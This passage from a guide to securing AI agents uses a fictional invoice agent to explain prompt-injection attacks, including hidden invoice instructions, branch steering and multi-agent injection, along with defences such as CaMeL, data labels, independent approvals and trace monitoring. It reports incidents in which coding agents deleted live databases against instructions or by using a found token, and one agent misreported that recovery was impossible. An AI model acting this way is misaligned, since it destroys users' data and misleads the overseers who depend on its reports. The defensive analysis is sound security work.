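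Meta's rule also has gaps. Its diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe, but Willison objected in a correction, quoted in a discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, that this combination can do harm even without access to private data. For example, if an agent reads suppliers' emails and manages a warehouse's delivery slots, a forged email could lead it to cancel a week of deliveries. Meta could answer that the delivery calendar is a sensitive system, which would bring in property B, but the rule would then depend on how well the company identifies its sensitive systems.

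Harmful text can also outlast a session. If a matching session saves a false note about a supplier, a later payment session may read the note as company data, even though the payment session appears to have only properties B and C. Meta allows an agent to move between configurations only if no attack can complete the path from untrusted input through sensitive access to an outside effect. The saved note would let an attack complete that path. The rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, so it would not stop the renewal of the document-signing subscription.

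### Separating the reader from the actor

In 2023, Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which divides the agent between two models, a planner and a reader. The planner has the tools and receives the clerk's request, but is never given untrusted text. Invoices and letters go to the reader, which has no tools. Ordinary software stores the reader's answers in named variables, which the planner can use without receiving their contents. The planner can trigger a comparison between the invoice amount and the purchase order without receiving either figure. An instruction hidden in the invoice therefore reaches only the reader, which cannot call tools.

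Completely separating untrusted content from sensitive actions can make an agent useless. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested this separation on software bugs described in reports from outsiders. An undefended agent fixed 61.2 per cent of the bugs and followed 97.0 per cent of the planted instructions. When the component that read the reports could pass nothing to the model that changed the code, both figures fell to zero, because that model had no description of the bug.

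Designers therefore let a little information through. The reader might return only a number, a yes or no, or a category from a fixed list, none of which can contain an instruction. Hu and colleagues instead allow short free-text hints, of up to 100 characters for the bug reports. The reader can see what the acting model has done so far, so it sends only what the next step needs, and a detector screens each hint. Their agent fixed 62.5 per cent of the bugs and followed none of the planted instructions.

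The researchers then attacked their own design. They could make the reader forward a malicious hint every time, and the acting model carried out the harmful action in 11 of 232 tasks (4.7 per cent). They offer no formal guarantee. A length limit also would not help with false bank details, because an account number fits into 100 characters.

### Fixing the plan before reading

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, adds a fixed plan to the Dual LLM pattern. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which Willison welcomed after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". It works in four steps:

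1. The planner reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted document, the reader extracts it and the interpreter stores it in a variable.
4. Before each call, the interpreter checks the origin and permitted readers of every value against the company's policies.

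An invoice cannot add steps to the program, but its contents can determine which of the planned steps run, an effect Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. If the program contains the line "if the invoice gives a new account, update the vendor record", whoever wrote the invoice decides whether the update happens. A safer branch would refer the invoice to a clerk. The architect should accept a branch only if a fraudster could trigger it without causing harm.

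However, a CaMeL agent can respond to unexpected results only if its program provides for them. If an invoice turns out to cover two purchase orders, an ordinary agent fetches the second order, but a CaMeL agent can't unless its program includes that step. Peters-Gill and colleagues trace most of the lost tasks to committing to a plan this early. In other failures, a sub-agent that could not find the requested data returned data for a different date or machine, and the program used it. Developers also have to document the format of every tool's results, because the planner writes its code before seeing any.

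The protection can fail when one agent passes text to another. In one of the researchers' tests, a user asked for a Slack message to a colleague summarizing job applicants. One agent queried the database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. All three ran CaMeL. The summary included an instruction planted in the database. The messaging agent received the summary as part of its user's request, added the planted instruction to its plan, and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

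The proposed remedy, Multi-CaMeL, gives each agent one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. If the invoice agent asks a sub-agent to find a delivery note, it should send the supplier's name through the data channel, since the name came from the invoice.

### Labels that follow the data

A fixed plan protects the choice of steps but not the values used in them. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, notes that isolation alone may still let an attacker manipulate the data passed to a correctly chosen tool. An attacker can do this with the forged letter because a plan for changing a bank account has to include the edit.

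Information-flow control, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s, works by labelling values. CaMeL's check on origins and readers is one version of it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft built another, FIDES, which they describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the two labels that each piece of data carries.

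An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from a mix of the two is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and only people on both lists may read anything derived from two sources. For example, if finance and legal may read a contract, and finance and procurement may read a purchase order, only finance may read a summary of both.

Software outside the model checks these labels against a policy before each call. Under the "trusted action" policy, the agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision and the arguments that matter are also trusted. The "permitted flow" policy lets the agent send data only to people who may read it. A tool that sends data needs to satisfy only one of these policies. The clerk can therefore ask the agent to email a contract to an outside lawyer, but an instruction found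 in an invoice cannot cause the same email.

Labels also catch leaks that an outbound allowlist lets through, such as the plausible email carrying sensitive data that *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyzes a similar case, in which an injected instruction makes the reader quote private notes in a reply that the planner then sends. A monitor that checks labels blocks this reply, but it also blocks every legitimate reply, because any text computed from private notes is labeled private.

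Someone has to assign the first labels. AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that most of these researchers use, came without any, so the FIDES team had to infer them. At the fictional company, mailbox content is clearly untrusted. A vendor record is harder to label, because an address copied into it from an email should stay untrusted. Otherwise, a later agent will treat the address as the company's own data. Labels also do not catch misreadings, so a number that the agent misreads in a trusted document is still labelled trusted.

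### An invoice that asks for new bank details

A request to change bank details can reach the invoice agent in two ways. An ordinary invoice may contain a hidden instruction to change the account, or the clerk may ask the agent to process a letter announcing a change. The letter can misdirect payments without any hidden instruction if the account number it gives is false.

| Design | Hidden instruction in an ordinary invoice | Forged letter in a requested change |
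|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model, or a filter | May stop the change | Misses it |
| Avoiding the lethal trifecta | Misses it if the agent cannot send data out | Misses it |
| Rule of Two | Flags it if the session can edit records | Flags it |
| Separate reader with short hints | Usually stops it | Misses it |
| Fixed plan without labels | Stops it if no branch edits the account | Misses it |
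| Labels, with a rule that account numbers must be trusted | Blocks the edit | Blocks the edit and flags it |

The fixed plan is the simplest answer to a hidden instruction, because it leaves no edit for anyone to approve. Only the Rule of Two and the labels catch the forged letter, and they can't tell it from a genuine one. Every supplier's letter comes from outside, so an honest change of bank also has to wait for a person. OpenAI distinguishes enforced controls, which block an action, from advisory checks, which recommend a closer look, and warns against relying on advisory checks alone for effects that must not happen automatically. Here an enforced control blocks the change, but the decision about the letter still depends on the person who reviews it.

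That person can undo the protection. Kolluri and colleagues let a user endorse untrusted data, which relabels it as trusted. In their example, an email contains a to-do list of ten items, and one endorsement lets the agent complete them all without ten separate approvals. But if the clerk endorses the bank letter just because it looks right, the fraudster's number becomes trusted data and passes every later label check. Before endorsing it, the clerk should confirm the change with the supplier, using contact details that were on file before the letter arrived.

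### Security gained and tasks lost

Tests from 2026 show large gains in security, with very different costs. The arrows compare an undefended agent with a defended one.

| Design and test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.5% → 0.0% | 61.9% → 30.9% |
| Twin Agent on AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.5% → 0.1% | 61.9% → 62.9% |
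| Multi-CaMeL, average of five models | 12.9% → 0.0% | 24.8 percentage points fewer, on a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance |

Hu and colleagues ran both AgentDojo tests and gave CaMeL only three attempts at each plan instead of ten, which lowered its score from about 35 per cent. Their attacks in that comparison were fixed in advance, so comparing the 0.1 per cent with the 4.7 per cent from their adaptive attack makes it look more reassuring than it is. With CaMeL on each agent but no separate data channel, 0.2 per cent of the multi-agent attacks still succeeded. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's data policies for these experiments, so their result of zero covers attacks that add steps to a plan but not those that insert false values, such as a fraudster's account number.

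Stronger models lose less. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 lost about 14 points on average with Multi-CaMeL. The invoice agent might lose even less, because developers could write and test one program for its routine invoices in advance.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to the defended agents, because a careful company would have someone approve every consequential action an undefended agent takes. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed without any approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent without labels completed 24.3 per cent of tasks this way, FIDES completed 50.1 per cent, and their own system, Prudentia, completed 59.1 per cent. Prudentia also tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can avoid forbidden steps.

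*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off for agents that run shell commands. Compared with a permissive sandbox that required approval for every action it could not prove safe, the paper's labelled shell needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task in office work and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of technical command-line work. However, it completed 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks, respectively. In a separate test without approvals, no attack succeeded, even when the researchers gave attackers full control of the model's output after an injection. The office test had only 17 tasks, and the attack test had 19 cases.

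### Attempted actions and completed effects

None of these designs keeps an agent from trying something harmful. OpenAI uses the example of a coding agent to show the difference between an attempt and its effect. A developer asks the agent to fix a bug in a parser, the part of a program that interprets its input. The agent is allowed to inspect the private repository, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, a proposed change for others to review. But the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test.

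If the agent obeys, the company's rules on packages and repository changes still block the installation and protect the test, and the agent's task scope lets it propose a fix but not merge one. The agent may waste time or propose a harmful change, but nothing reaches production. A security team that counted only attempts would record a failure even though the controls worked. Counting attempts is still useful because it shows how often the team relies on those controls.

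Flowsh, by Kim and colleagues, lets a shell command run but holds its file changes in a separate layer. When the command finishes, Flowsh checks the labels and either applies the changes or asks the user to approve or discard them all together. A network request can't be undone, so Flowsh checks each one before it goes out.

The invoice company could treat bank details the same way. The agent would enter a new account number as a pending change, and the payment service would keep using the old account until a clerk confirms the new one with the supplier. A forged letter would then leave a false entry in a queue, but an honest supplier would wait a day or two for its new account to take effect.

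## Deciding what the agent may finish without approval

Confirming a new account number with the supplier takes a clerk's time and delays the payment. If a clerk had to check all 400 daily invoices this way, the company would gain little from having an agent. The company therefore has to decide in advance which actions the agent may finish without a person's approval.

### Sorting actions by impact, likelihood of error and reversibility

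The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they do not provide a scale. An architect could take each tool through four steps:

1. Write down the worst result of a single call, and of the same call repeated all day.
2. Find out whether staff could undo that result, and whether they would notice it in time.
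3. Estimate how often the agent will get the call wrong. Rate the likelihood as high if untrusted content supplies any of the details.
4. If the impact is low, let the agent finish alone. If it is high and staff cannot undo it, require approval or set a limit low enough for the company to accept the loss. For anything in between, set a limit and prepare a recovery path.

A low likelihood of error should not justify a looser control, because likelihood is the hardest of the three factors to estimate and a fraudster who finds wording that deceives the agent can turn a rare error into a daily one. A high likelihood can still justify a stricter control.

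As a shortcut, OpenAI treats production changes, movements of sensitive data, and material external or financial actions as consequential from the start. The company deploying the agent should define an enforced limit, the required approval and a recovery path for each. The table defines these for the invoice agent's eight tools. Its ratings are judgments about the fictional company.

| Tool | Impact | Likelihood of error | Can staff undo it? | Limit | Approver | Recovery path |
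|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mailbox | Medium | Low | No | Accounts mailbox only | None | Block outgoing messages and check what left |
| Send email | Medium | Medium | No | Supplier addresses on file, standard wording | Clerk, for any other message | Send a correction |
| Read purchase orders | Low | Low | No | Current supplier | None | None needed |
| Read vendor records | Medium | Low | No | Current supplier, last four digits of the account | None | As for the mailbox |
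| Edit vendor records | High | High | Until the next payment | Pending changes only | Clerk with the right to edit these records | Restore the previous version |
| Submit payment | High | Low | Rarely | Amount on the purchase order, account on file, one payment per invoice, payment and daily caps | None within the limits, otherwise a finance supervisor | Cancel before the evening payment run, or ask the bank to recall it |
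| Query the document store | Medium | Low | No | Current supplier | None | As for the mailbox |
| Run jobs on the automation server | High | Medium | Depends on the job | Scan conversion only, on the separate converter | The server's owner, for any other job | Convert the original scan again |

Nobody can undo a read, but asking a person to approve each one would produce hundreds of requests a day for little benefit. It is better to set narrow limits on what the agent can read and send. An edit to a vendor record is easy to reverse until a payment relies on it, so a person has to approve a new bank account before it takes effect. The document-signing renewal has no purchase order, so it falls outside the payment limits and goes to the supervisor. If the supervisor isn't authorized to sign contracts, someone who is must decide.

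### An approval the agent cannot give itself

An approval lowers the maximum completed effect only if it is independent, meaning that the agent cannot grant it, skip it or choose who gives it. OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, which for a payment means the payment service. If only the harness enforces approval, an agent that reaches the service through a script or a password it has found can bypass the supervisor. The payment service should therefore hold any payment outside the limits until the supervisor approves it on a separate page, under a login that the agent cannot use.

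The person who gave the agent the task should not approve its actions, because that person may be misusing the agent. A second agent is a weak substitute if it reads the same invoice, since one hidden instruction could mislead both. The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on moderate-stakes actions and adding a human approver when the stakes are high. They also want agents to stop and escalate when uncertain, so an unanswered approval request should be treated as refused when it expires.

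The approver needs enough information to decide whether to refuse a request. According to OpenAI, that means the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because the name of a familiar service is not enough. If an invoice agent asks only to use the payment service, the approver has nothing to check. A better request would specify a payment of $4,200 from the company's operating account to an account ending in 7731, and note that this account replaced the supplier's previous one yesterday.

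Those details should come from the payment service and the vendor record. If the agent writes the request, it can leave out the change of account or explain it away. Anthropic had the same problem when building an automated checker for its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the engineers remove the agent's own messages from what the checker reads, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. A human approver can be just as easy to persuade. The approval should also apply only to the payment shown, and lapse if the amount or account changes.

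### Why the agent must not decide when to ask

In the agencies' software-update scenario, the malicious insider got the agent to delete the firewall logs by adding "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs" to a patching request. Even an instruction to seek approval for dangerous actions might not have prevented this, because the request presented the deletion as housekeeping.

The agencies therefore recommend that system designers or operators decide when an action needs approval. They recommend quarantining every request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed it. This rule depends on the type of action, so the insider can't avoid review by making the request sound harmless. The agencies recommend similar checkpoints for system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records.

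Even a separate model that checks an agent's actions is often wrong about whether the user has permitted them. Anthropic tested its checker on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what a user wanted, and the checker let 17 per cent of them through. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, does not authorise overwriting a project's shared history. An agent that decided for itself when to ask for approval would face the same difficulty, and it would be judging an action it had just chosen.

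### Approval fatigue

People who see too many approval requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users accept 97 per cent of permission requests, up from 93 per cent in an earlier count. Most requests are harmless, so the high rate does not prove that users are careless.

In a more worrying controlled test, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with Claude Code and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The automated checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

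Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no real project to protect, so developers at work may be more careful. The result also covers shell commands, which are harder to read than a payment to a named supplier. But the decline over the session is a good reason to keep approval requests rare, and to share them among reviewers when they are frequent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

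Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste, since a user can dislike a harmless plan. Still, people seem to engage more with one large decision than with many small ones. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had either run Claude Code with permission checks off or told it to stop asking about shell commands.

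Isolation removes some requests safely, because a command that can affect only a sealed environment does not need a person's permission. Two vendors have published figures:

- Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports 84 per cent fewer permission requests in internal use, with limits on both the files and the network addresses that Claude Code could reach.
- Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, found that isolated agents stopped 40 per cent less often than others.

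The two measures differ, and both companies were describing their own products. Every 100 interruptions would fall to 16 by one figure and to 60 by the other. Isolation would help the invoice agent less, because only scan conversion happens in a sealed environment, and a payment takes effect at the bank wherever the agent runs.

An automated checker can remove more approval requests. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, say that Cursor's checker blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and that about 7 per cent of conversations lead to any interruption. When the checker blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue. Such a checker could flag odd payments for the invoice agent's supervisor, but it would be only advisory, so the payment limits have to stay in force whatever its result.

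### The reviewer's load at 400 invoices a day

The following figures assume one approval per invoice, five minutes for a proper check and an eight-hour day.

| Invoices that need approval | Requests a day | Total reviewing time | Time per request with one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 20% | 80 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 6 minutes |
| All | 400 | 33 hours 20 minutes | 72 seconds |

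If 5 per cent of invoices need approval, a supervisor can call a supplier about a doubtful one and still do other work. At 20 per cent, reviewing is nearly a full-time job, and the fiftieth request arrives after about four hours. Reviewing every invoice would take more than four people. If a company assigned only one, that person would have 72 seconds per invoice, too little for a proper check, but every payment would still be recorded as approved by a person.

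Requiring approval for each call instead of each invoice would be far worse, because the agent makes about 2,000 calls a day and a single reviewer working eight hours would have just over 14 seconds for each.

The company can lower the percentage by improving the limits. If many requests concern invoices that differ from the purchase order by a few cents because of rounding, a fixed tolerance would eliminate those requests without anyone having to trust the agent more.

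### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had been building an application with the agent for nine days. SaaStr says the losses included 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which bars all changes to the system, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

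Those instructions existed only as text in the conversation. The application used a single database for development and live data, and the agent could write to it, so its deletion command ran without approval. The agent later wrote that it had panicked after some queries returned nothing. That explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because the model generated it when questioned afterward.

The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the old data would not work. He tried anyway and recovered it. A company that had relied on the agent's answer might have given up on data it could still restore, so staff need recovery instructions that do not come from the agent.

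Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate development and live databases, better tools for restoring earlier versions, and a mode that limits the agent to discussion and planning. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a code freeze, because a user still has to choose it.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads live data through a read-only copy. When a user publishes a new version, Replit flags database changes that could remove data, offers a test on a temporary copy, and applies the changes only after the user approves. A removed database can be recovered for seven days. Some risk remains at the approval step, because the agent can restructure the development database and publishing applies those changes to the live one. For example, if a column has been renamed and the user does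 not confirm the rename, the column's data is lost.

### Designs that make mistakes reversible

A draft has no effect until someone releases it. The invoice agent could prepare an unusual email or payment and leave it in a queue. The supervisor could then review several finished items together instead of answering questions throughout the day. Coding agents do the same when they open a draft pull request.

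Delayed execution gives staff time to cancel an action after the agent has finished. A 2026 incident shows why the delay must apply to every way of carrying out the action. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a Cursor agent used by PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's live database and all its volume-level backups in one call. The outage lasted 30 hours. The hosting company, Railway, already delayed deletions for 48 hours when a person made them through its dashboard, but its API, the interface that programs use, deleted data immediately.

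Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found a long-lived token on a developer's machine. On the company's blog, Abdelwahab notes that Railway's protections covered the screens people click through, while agents tend to use the API and MCP. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay on volume deletions to the API. Railway eventually restored the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), but PocketOS had at first heard that the data could not be restored. Backups are dependable for recovery only if the agent's credentials cannot delete them.

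A delay also helps only if somebody learns of the action before the delay ends. A 48-hour delay that starts on Friday evening may end before anyone is back at work to notice the action. The invoice company could hold the day's payments until an evening run and send the supervisor a list of them an hour before, with new suppliers and unusual amounts at the top.

Versioned data keeps the old value whenever someone changes a record, so staff can restore a supplier's previous account number and see which task replaced it.

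Spending limits allow some permanent losses but cap their size. With a limit of $2,000 per payment, 400 wrong payments could still cost $800,000 in a day. Adding a daily limit of $10,000 per receiving bank account would stop a fraudster with a single account after five $2,000 payments. Suppliers with larger bills would also reach the limit, and their invoices would go to the supervisor. These amounts are illustrative, and the company should set its own based on the loss it could absorb.

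### How far autonomy should go

The six agencies and OpenAI disagree about whether an agent should pay invoices. The agencies would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks because methods for evaluating them are immature and may give different results after a small change of wording. Faults in privileges, behaviour and system structure can also combine unpredictably. Until practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. For repetitive work, they suggest considering other solutions first, including dropping the process.

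In its guide, OpenAI also recommends starting with a clearly defined purpose and limited access. As a team gains evidence that the limits work, it can consider giving the agent more capabilities. OpenAI argues that controls that obstruct legitimate work push employees towards less governed tools.

Events since May support the agencies' caution. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that got into other organisations' systems during testing, and one of Anthropic's cases went undetected for months. If leading AI companies misjudge how well they have contained their own models, an accounts department could easily make the same mistake with its agents. However, several of these models were attempting cybersecurity challenges, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent with a narrow payment permission would go wrong.

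The two positions are closer in practice than their main recommendations suggest. The agencies also recommend graduated autonomy, and their call for human approval of high-stakes actions assumes that agents will sometimes be involved in them. The invoice company can satisfy much of the stricter advice by having the agent match documents and draft payments, while a conventional program pays exact matches and a person decides the rest, so the agent's judgment never releases money. OpenAI's approach is more attractive for invoices with discrepancies, where a fixed program has to stop but an agent might resolve the problem.

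### Evidence for expanding autonomy

The company could widen the agent's authority in stages. The percentages are targets that it would have to check against its own invoices.

| Stage | The agent finishes alone | A person decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matching and drafting | Every payment |
| 2 | Payments that match exactly, within all limits | About 20% of invoices |
| 3 | Also small discrepancies of approved kinds | About 5%, including new suppliers, changed accounts and new commitments |

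Stage 1 would need more than four reviewers at full volume, so the company should begin with a fraction of its invoices. Before each step up, OpenAI recommends that the security team document credible failures and abuses, establish what could influence the agent's decisions, and confirm that someone has approved the additional authority. Monitoring and recovery must still work for the wider role, so staff should practise restoring a vendor record and cancelling a payment before the agent may act without their approval.

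A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If reviewers find no errors in *n* randomly chosen invoices, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, by a standard statistical rule for 95 per cent confidence. Suppose they check 20 invoices a day for 20 working days and find no errors. The rate could be as high as 3/400, or 0.75 per cent, which would mean three wrong payments a day if the company processes 400 invoices daily. To be confident of no more than one wrong payment a week, the company would need to check about 6,000 invoices without finding an error, which would take 300 working days at 20 a day.

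The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice errors. If they approve every request, the agent may be reliable, or the reviewers may not be reading the requests. The company can check by adding a few invoices with known faults to the queue, with payment blocked, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Neither the calculation nor this test measures resistance to fraud, because a fraudster's invoice is not a random draw from past ones. To measure that, the company needs to test the limits with deliberate attacks.

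An organization should be able to reduce an agent's autonomy as easily as it extends it. The agencies recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to widen an agent's scope and when to reduce it after failures. If a wrong payment passes every limit, that type of invoice should go back to human approval until someone finds out how it got through. The agent should also go back a stage when it gets a new model or tool, because its earlier record comes from a different system.

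## Monitoring chains of actions

A company can send a type of invoice back to human approval only after someone notices that a payment went wrong. The controls described so far may miss a faulty payment, because most of them check each call separately and a fraud can consist entirely of permitted calls. Monitoring has to cover the whole action chain, which is the ordered series of actions an agent takes in one task, including work it hands to other agents.

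### Three permitted calls that add up to a fraud

Suppose the fictional company had connected its invoice agent before requiring confirmation of new bank accounts. An email arrives with an invoice and a fraudster's forged notice of new bank details. The agent reads the email, enters the new account in the vendor record and pays the invoice, which sends the money to the fraudster. All three calls pass their checks because the agent is allowed to read the accounts mailbox and edit vendor records, the amount is within the payment limit, and the account matches the one the agent has just put on file.

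Holding new accounts for confirmation prevents this, but the same chain of actions could happen again if an administrator switched off the hold by mistake or a clerk confirmed an account without calling the supplier.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) describes a similar pair of runs from the banking tests in AgentDojo. Both runs read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the honest run, the lookup returns the supplier's account number as a past recipient, but in the attacked run the account number appears only in the text of an email. A check on the payment alone cannot distinguish the two runs.

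The order of the calls is not enough to identify fraud either, because a real change of a supplier's bank details leads to the same read, edit and payment as a fraudulent one. The monitor also needs data on where the account number came from and whether anyone confirmed it, so the company has to record both.

### What to record for each action

| Field | Entry for the payment |
|---|---|
| Requester | Accounts clerk |
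| Agent | Invoice agent, with its version |
| Task | Process invoice 2214 |
| Tool | Submit payment |
| Arguments | Vendor 310, $1,850 |
| Destination | Account ending in 7731 |
| Decision | Allowed, no approval required |
| Result | Paid, with the bank's reference number |

OpenAI's minimum list is similar but also includes the context and policy behind each decision, with sensitive content reduced or removed. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields, including the source of the data, the number of any approval, and the state of the affected record before and after the action. If an agent changes the account number in a vendor record, for example, staff need the earlier state to restore the old number.

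A trace ID can serve as the correlation number linking records from different systems. The harness creates it when a task starts and sends it with every call, and the gateway, the payment service and any sub-agents copy it into their own logs. Each action in the trace, called a span, has its own number and the number of its parent, the span that started it. A search for the trace ID returns the records for the whole task, and the parent numbers show which agent took each action. The delegation chain shows whose authority each agent was using.

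The shortened trace below shows the fraud in six spans, all with the trace ID 7f3a, the clerk as requester and invoice 2214 as the task.

| Span | Parent | Time | Operation | Arguments and destination | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 09:14:02 | `invoke_agent invoice-agent` | Invoice 2214 | Allowed | Task finished |
| 2 | 1 | 09:14:05 | `execute_tool read_mailbox` | Message 88 | Allowed | Invoice and notice of new bank details |
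| 3 | 1 | 09:14:11 | `invoke_agent document-search` | Delivery note for invoice 2214 | Allowed | Note found |
| 4 | 3 | 09:14:13 | `execute_tool query_documents` | Vendor 310 | Allowed | One document |
| 5 | 1 | 09:14:26 | `execute_tool edit_vendor` | Vendor 310, account ending in 7731 | Allowed | Replaced account ending in 0462 |
| 6 | 1 | 09:14:39 | `execute_tool submit_payment` | $1,850 to account ending in 7731 | Allowed | Paid |

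The problem appears only when someone compares spans 5 and 6. The agent paid an account that it had entered 13 seconds earlier, and no span records a confirmation.

### Gateway, endpoint and harness records

A company can collect these records in three places. OpenAI describes what each contributes.

| Source | What its records show | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The action the agent attempted and the authority it used | The edit, the payment and the permissions that allowed them |
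| Endpoint, the machine where the agent runs | The state of the agent and the machine at the time | Whether the agent was running the approved code |
| Harness | The purpose of the action and the credentials used | The agent treated the notice of new bank details as part of processing the invoice |

Only the harness records help explain why the agent acted. They may include the model's own account of its reasons, which can be wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies therefore recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. If the invoice agent reports that it checked the new account with the supplier, the gateway should have a record of an email to the supplier's address on file. If there is no such record, that is a good reason to hold the payment.

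### OpenTelemetry's names for agent records

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting traces and other records from software. Its conventions for AI agents give common actions standard names, so one search can cover products from several vendors. The sample trace follows documentation from the monitoring company Honeycomb, in which each span's name is `invoke_agent` or `execute_tool` followed by the name of the agent or tool. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.39 added conventions for MCP.

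The names may still change, since OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still had the status "Development" in April 2026. It also said that existing products following version 1.36 or earlier should not switch to a newer version by default. Two products may therefore use different names for the same fact, and the company has to translate them into one set before its rules will work.

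The standard fields also omit some of what an investigator needs. TinyFish, a commentary on the conventions, notes that the agent's ID, name and version identify the software that ran, but not who authorised it or under what constraints. The company deploying the agent has to add its own fields for the requester, the task and the decision.

### Fixed rules over sequences

A fixed rule can catch the fraud in the sample trace by requiring a person to confirm a new account before the first payment to it:

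```
when an agent asks to pay a vendor:
    change = latest change to this vendor's bank account
    if there is a change, and the payment goes to the new account:
        look for a confirmation of this change
            made after the change
            by a person allowed to edit vendor records
        if there is none:
            hold the payment
            alert the finance supervisor
```

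The rule checks the company's own logs for the change and the confirmation, so the agent's explanation does not affect the result. It also looks for a missing step. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) observes that guard models (AI models that judge whether an agent is behaving safely) mostly look for forbidden actions. The payment in the example is not forbidden, but it lacks a required confirmation.

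Researchers have built several systems that enforce such rules while an agent runs:

- *Sapien* (2026) describes the permitted sequences and refuses any call that would take the run outside them. It can carry values from one step to the next, for example to require that a payment use the account number from an earlier lookup.
- *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each call against trusted records and a journal of earlier events, and does not accept text returned by a tool as evidence. If a call needs the customer's confirmation, the customer gives it on a trusted screen.
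- *VIGIL* (2026) translates a policy and the record of the run into a logical formula, which a solver checks before each decision.
- *MI9* (2025) tracks every agent's progress through patterns that can include a required order, a time limit or a second person's approval of a transfer. Its designers would rather miss an occasional violation than halt legitimate work.

A list of permitted sequences suits the invoice agent because routine invoices follow much the same path. For a general assistant, it is probably easier to list the few sequences that must not happen.

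Kekatos and colleagues tested simple rules by replaying recorded AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o. Their five general rules required prior approval for deletions, payments, outgoing data, settings changes and the removal of protections. The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1 per cent), but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3 per cent). In the banking tests, they flagged 97.4 per cent of successful attacks and 79.2 per cent of harmless runs.

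The false alarms came largely from missing information. AgentDojo gives the user no chance to approve actions after the initial instruction, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. Replacing the banking rule on payments with one that flagged only payments to unknown recipients reduced false alarms from 44 to 24 per cent, but it also reduced detection from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. The 24 per cent figure comes from only 25 harmless banking runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11.5 to 43.4 per cent. The invoice company should do better because it records confirmations, which AgentDojo does not.

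The replay also shows how little time there is to act. The general rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4 per cent of the successful attacks, usually just one call earlier. They raised it at that call in another 17.7 per cent, and never in the rest. The rule has to run at the gateway or the payment service, where it can hold the call, because a report an hour later would be too late for most of these attacks. According to *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), CaMeLoT tests an agent's whole plan against its rules before the first step.

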